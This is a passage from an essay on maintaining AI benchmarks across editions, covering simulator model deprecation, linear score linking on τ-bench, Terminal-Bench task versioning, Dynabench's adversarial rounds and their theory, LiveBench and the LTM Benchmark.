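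*Lost in Conversation* uses GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. *Divergent Paths*, published in October 2026, used the same model, so it was still available until recently. Once OpenAI withdraws it, anyone who repeats the *Lost in Conversation* experiment will have to simulate the user with another model, and will not know how much of any difference from the 2025 results comes from that change.

Testers can reduce the risk by specifying an exact version of the model that simulates the user. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests supported by the UK government, uses a dated version of GPT-4.1 to simulate the customer in τ²-bench. This prevents silent updates, but the provider could still shut the model down. An open-weight model avoids both problems, although it may imitate a customer less well. If a replacement is unavoidable, the benchmark's makers should run several agents with both the old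 and new simulated users while both are available.

### Linking two editions

Running the same systems on both editions makes it possible to estimate how scores on one convert to scores on the other. Let M be the mean score of these reference systems and S the standard deviation of their scores. A score x on the old edition then corresponds to a score y on the new one:

y = M_new + (S_new/S_old) × (x − M_old).

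For example, Princeton University has two lists of results. *τ-bench (airline, original)* gives the scores of 13 agents on all 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the scores of 13 agents on the 26 tasks without known faults.

| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 21.3% | 32.1% |
| Highest score | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Mean | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Standard deviation | 11.7 points | 16.2 points |

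The formula converts 50% on the full set to 62.0 + (16.2/11.7) × 5.6, or about 70%, on the clean tasks, and 25% to about 35%. Adding the average gain of 17.6 points to every score would give 68% and 43%. This simpler method works reasonably well near the middle but overestimates a weak agent's score by 8 points, because removing the faulty tasks also spread the scores out.

Even the better formula assumes that two agents with the same old score should get the same new score. The Princeton averages imply that agents passed about 25% of the faulty tasks. They may have passed some of these by doing exactly what an incorrect answer key required.

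Suppose two agents each pass 25 of 50 tasks, and the benchmark's makers then correct six answer keys that required cancelling flights in violation of the policy. The first agent had followed the policy and failed all six tasks, so the correction raises its score from 50% to 62%. The second had cancelled the flights and passed all six, so its score falls from 50% to 38%. Both agents started at 50%, so no formula can produce both new scores from the old score alone. The reference systems can show only the average effect of the correction, which is zero for these two agents.

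Another way to compare scores across editions is to keep some questions unchanged. Suppose last year's best agent got 60 of 100 questions right. This year's edition keeps those 100 and adds 100 new ones, and a new agent gets 70 of the old questions and 50 of the new ones right. Its total is also 60%, but it scores 10 points higher on the shared questions. The new questions are probably harder, so the totals are equal despite the improvement.

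However, the new agent may have seen the shared questions in its training data. The longer makers reuse a question to link editions, the more time it has to leak, and leaks are the problem that renewing the test is meant to solve. Makers can keep the shared questions private, but then outsiders cannot check them for faults like those in τ-bench.

The safest course is to rerun systems on the changed test rather than convert their old scores. A May 2026 update to Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, corrected 28 tasks. Pass rates rose most where agents had failed because of outdated software, insufficient resources or instructions that did not match the tests, so an agent's gain depended on which of these problems had affected it. A later edition, Terminal-Bench 4.0, removed eight tasks and fixed 19.

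Each Terminal-Bench task now has its own version number. The makers can keep old results for unchanged tasks, regrade saved attempts when only the grading changes, and rerun agents only when necessary. The same approach would also work for conversational tests if the makers save every conversation. They can regrade saved conversations after correcting an answer key, but they have to rerun conversations when they change the simulated customer's instructions, because the new instructions can change everything that follows.

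### Questions chosen to defeat the current model

Dynabench makes comparison harder still, because its new examples depend partly on the current model. People writing the examples see the model's answer immediately and can keep trying until it makes a mistake, but other people must be able to get the example right (Kiela et al., 2021). The collected examples can then be used to train the next model, which people try to fool in turn. The platform began with four tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

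The share of attempts that defeat a model depends on the people writing them as well as on the model. If the share falls from 40% to 30%, the new model may be better, or the writers may be less inventive. A fairer comparison would run the old and new models on all the examples from every round, although examples written against one model will still tend to be harder for that model than for others.

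MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium best known for its tests of computing speed, took over Dynabench in 2022. The platform later hosted other groups' projects, such as DataPerf, a set of contests about improving training data. It became more a place to run experiments than a single benchmark with regular new rounds.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied the procedure mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their first setup, data collection and training alternate. People find the examples that the current model gets wrong, and the next model trains on a mixture of these and the earlier data. They assume that training always produces a model that errs on at most a small share ε of this mixture.

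A vote among three successive models shows why the first rounds help. The first model errs on at most ε of ordinary examples. The second trains on equal parts ordinary examples and examples the first model got wrong. It errs on at most ε of this mixture, so it errs on at most 2ε of either half. The two models are therefore both wrong on the same example for at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of ordinary examples.

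The third model trains on equal parts of ordinary examples, the first model's failures and the second model's failures, so it errs on at most 3ε of each part. The first and third models are both wrong on at most 3ε² of ordinary examples, and the second and third are both wrong on at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε². A majority vote fails only if at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 11ε² of examples. If ε is 1%, the vote errs on at most 0.11%.

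Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that in some cases further rounds never reduce the error below the order of ε². As the mixture gains more parts, a model can do badly on any one part and still have a low average error, so fixing the latest failures can bring back older ones.

Mistakes in the expected answers make the result worse. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions and, independently, 2% of the expected answers are wrong. The model then disagrees with the answer key on about 4% of questions, and it is right in half of these cases. Training the next model on these apparent failures would therefore teach it something false half the time. τ-bench is a different kind of test, but the fault rate in its answer keys was much higher than 2%.

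In a more complex design, each step of the main procedure contains a smaller dynamic benchmark. With two levels, the error can fall to the order of ε³. If ε is 1%, ε² is one in ten thousand and ε³ is one in a million, before multiplying by constants like the 11 above. But running three small rounds inside each of three large ones requires training nine models and collecting new examples between most of them. Simulations on two standard datasets supported the theory.

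These results concern how much models improve when trained on their failures. They don't show that a renewed test ranks systems badly, and they don't apply to tests like LiveBench, which draw new questions from recent sources regardless of what current models get wrong.

### Who keeps a test up to date

LiveBench appeared in June 2024, and its makers updated it in July, August and November 2024 and again in 2025. Each edition is dated, so researchers can say which one they used. The makers also delay publishing the newest questions, and about 30% of the benchmark's questions were still private after the November 2024 update. Because the questions are separate and a program can check the answers, the makers can replace some questions without affecting the others.

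GoodAI also intended to keep changing the LTM Benchmark, which it described in March 2024 as "in constant evolution" and as a goal post that it would keep moving as agents improved. This suited GoodAI, which wanted to find the next weakness in its own agents, but it made progress hard for anyone else to follow. At that time, no agent passed the test that asks for a quotation in a later reply, and GoodAI planned to make the instructions more explicit. In the conference version, GPT-4 turbo passed all three tests of this kind when they were mixed with other tasks. The improvement might reflect a better model or just clearer instructions.

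The conference version's eleven scenarios omit two other tests from March 2024, which asked about lists of facts and instructions. The published results end with that version, so the LTM Benchmark changed quickly for less than a year and then stopped being a current guide to agents. LiveBench had a public leaderboard to maintain, whereas the LTM Benchmark was mainly an internal tool for GoodAI and was expensive to run.

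Anyone who revived the LTM Benchmark today would need reference systems to link new scores to the old ones. The plain open models remain available, but they scored close to zero at memory spans of 32,000 tokens or more, so they could not show whether a new edition was easier or harder at those lengths. Llama 3 70B with GoodAI's memory system would be more useful, since its scores held up at long spans. But testing one system can only show how far scores have shifted. The linear formula also needs the change in their spread, and measuring that takes at least two systems, preferably many more.
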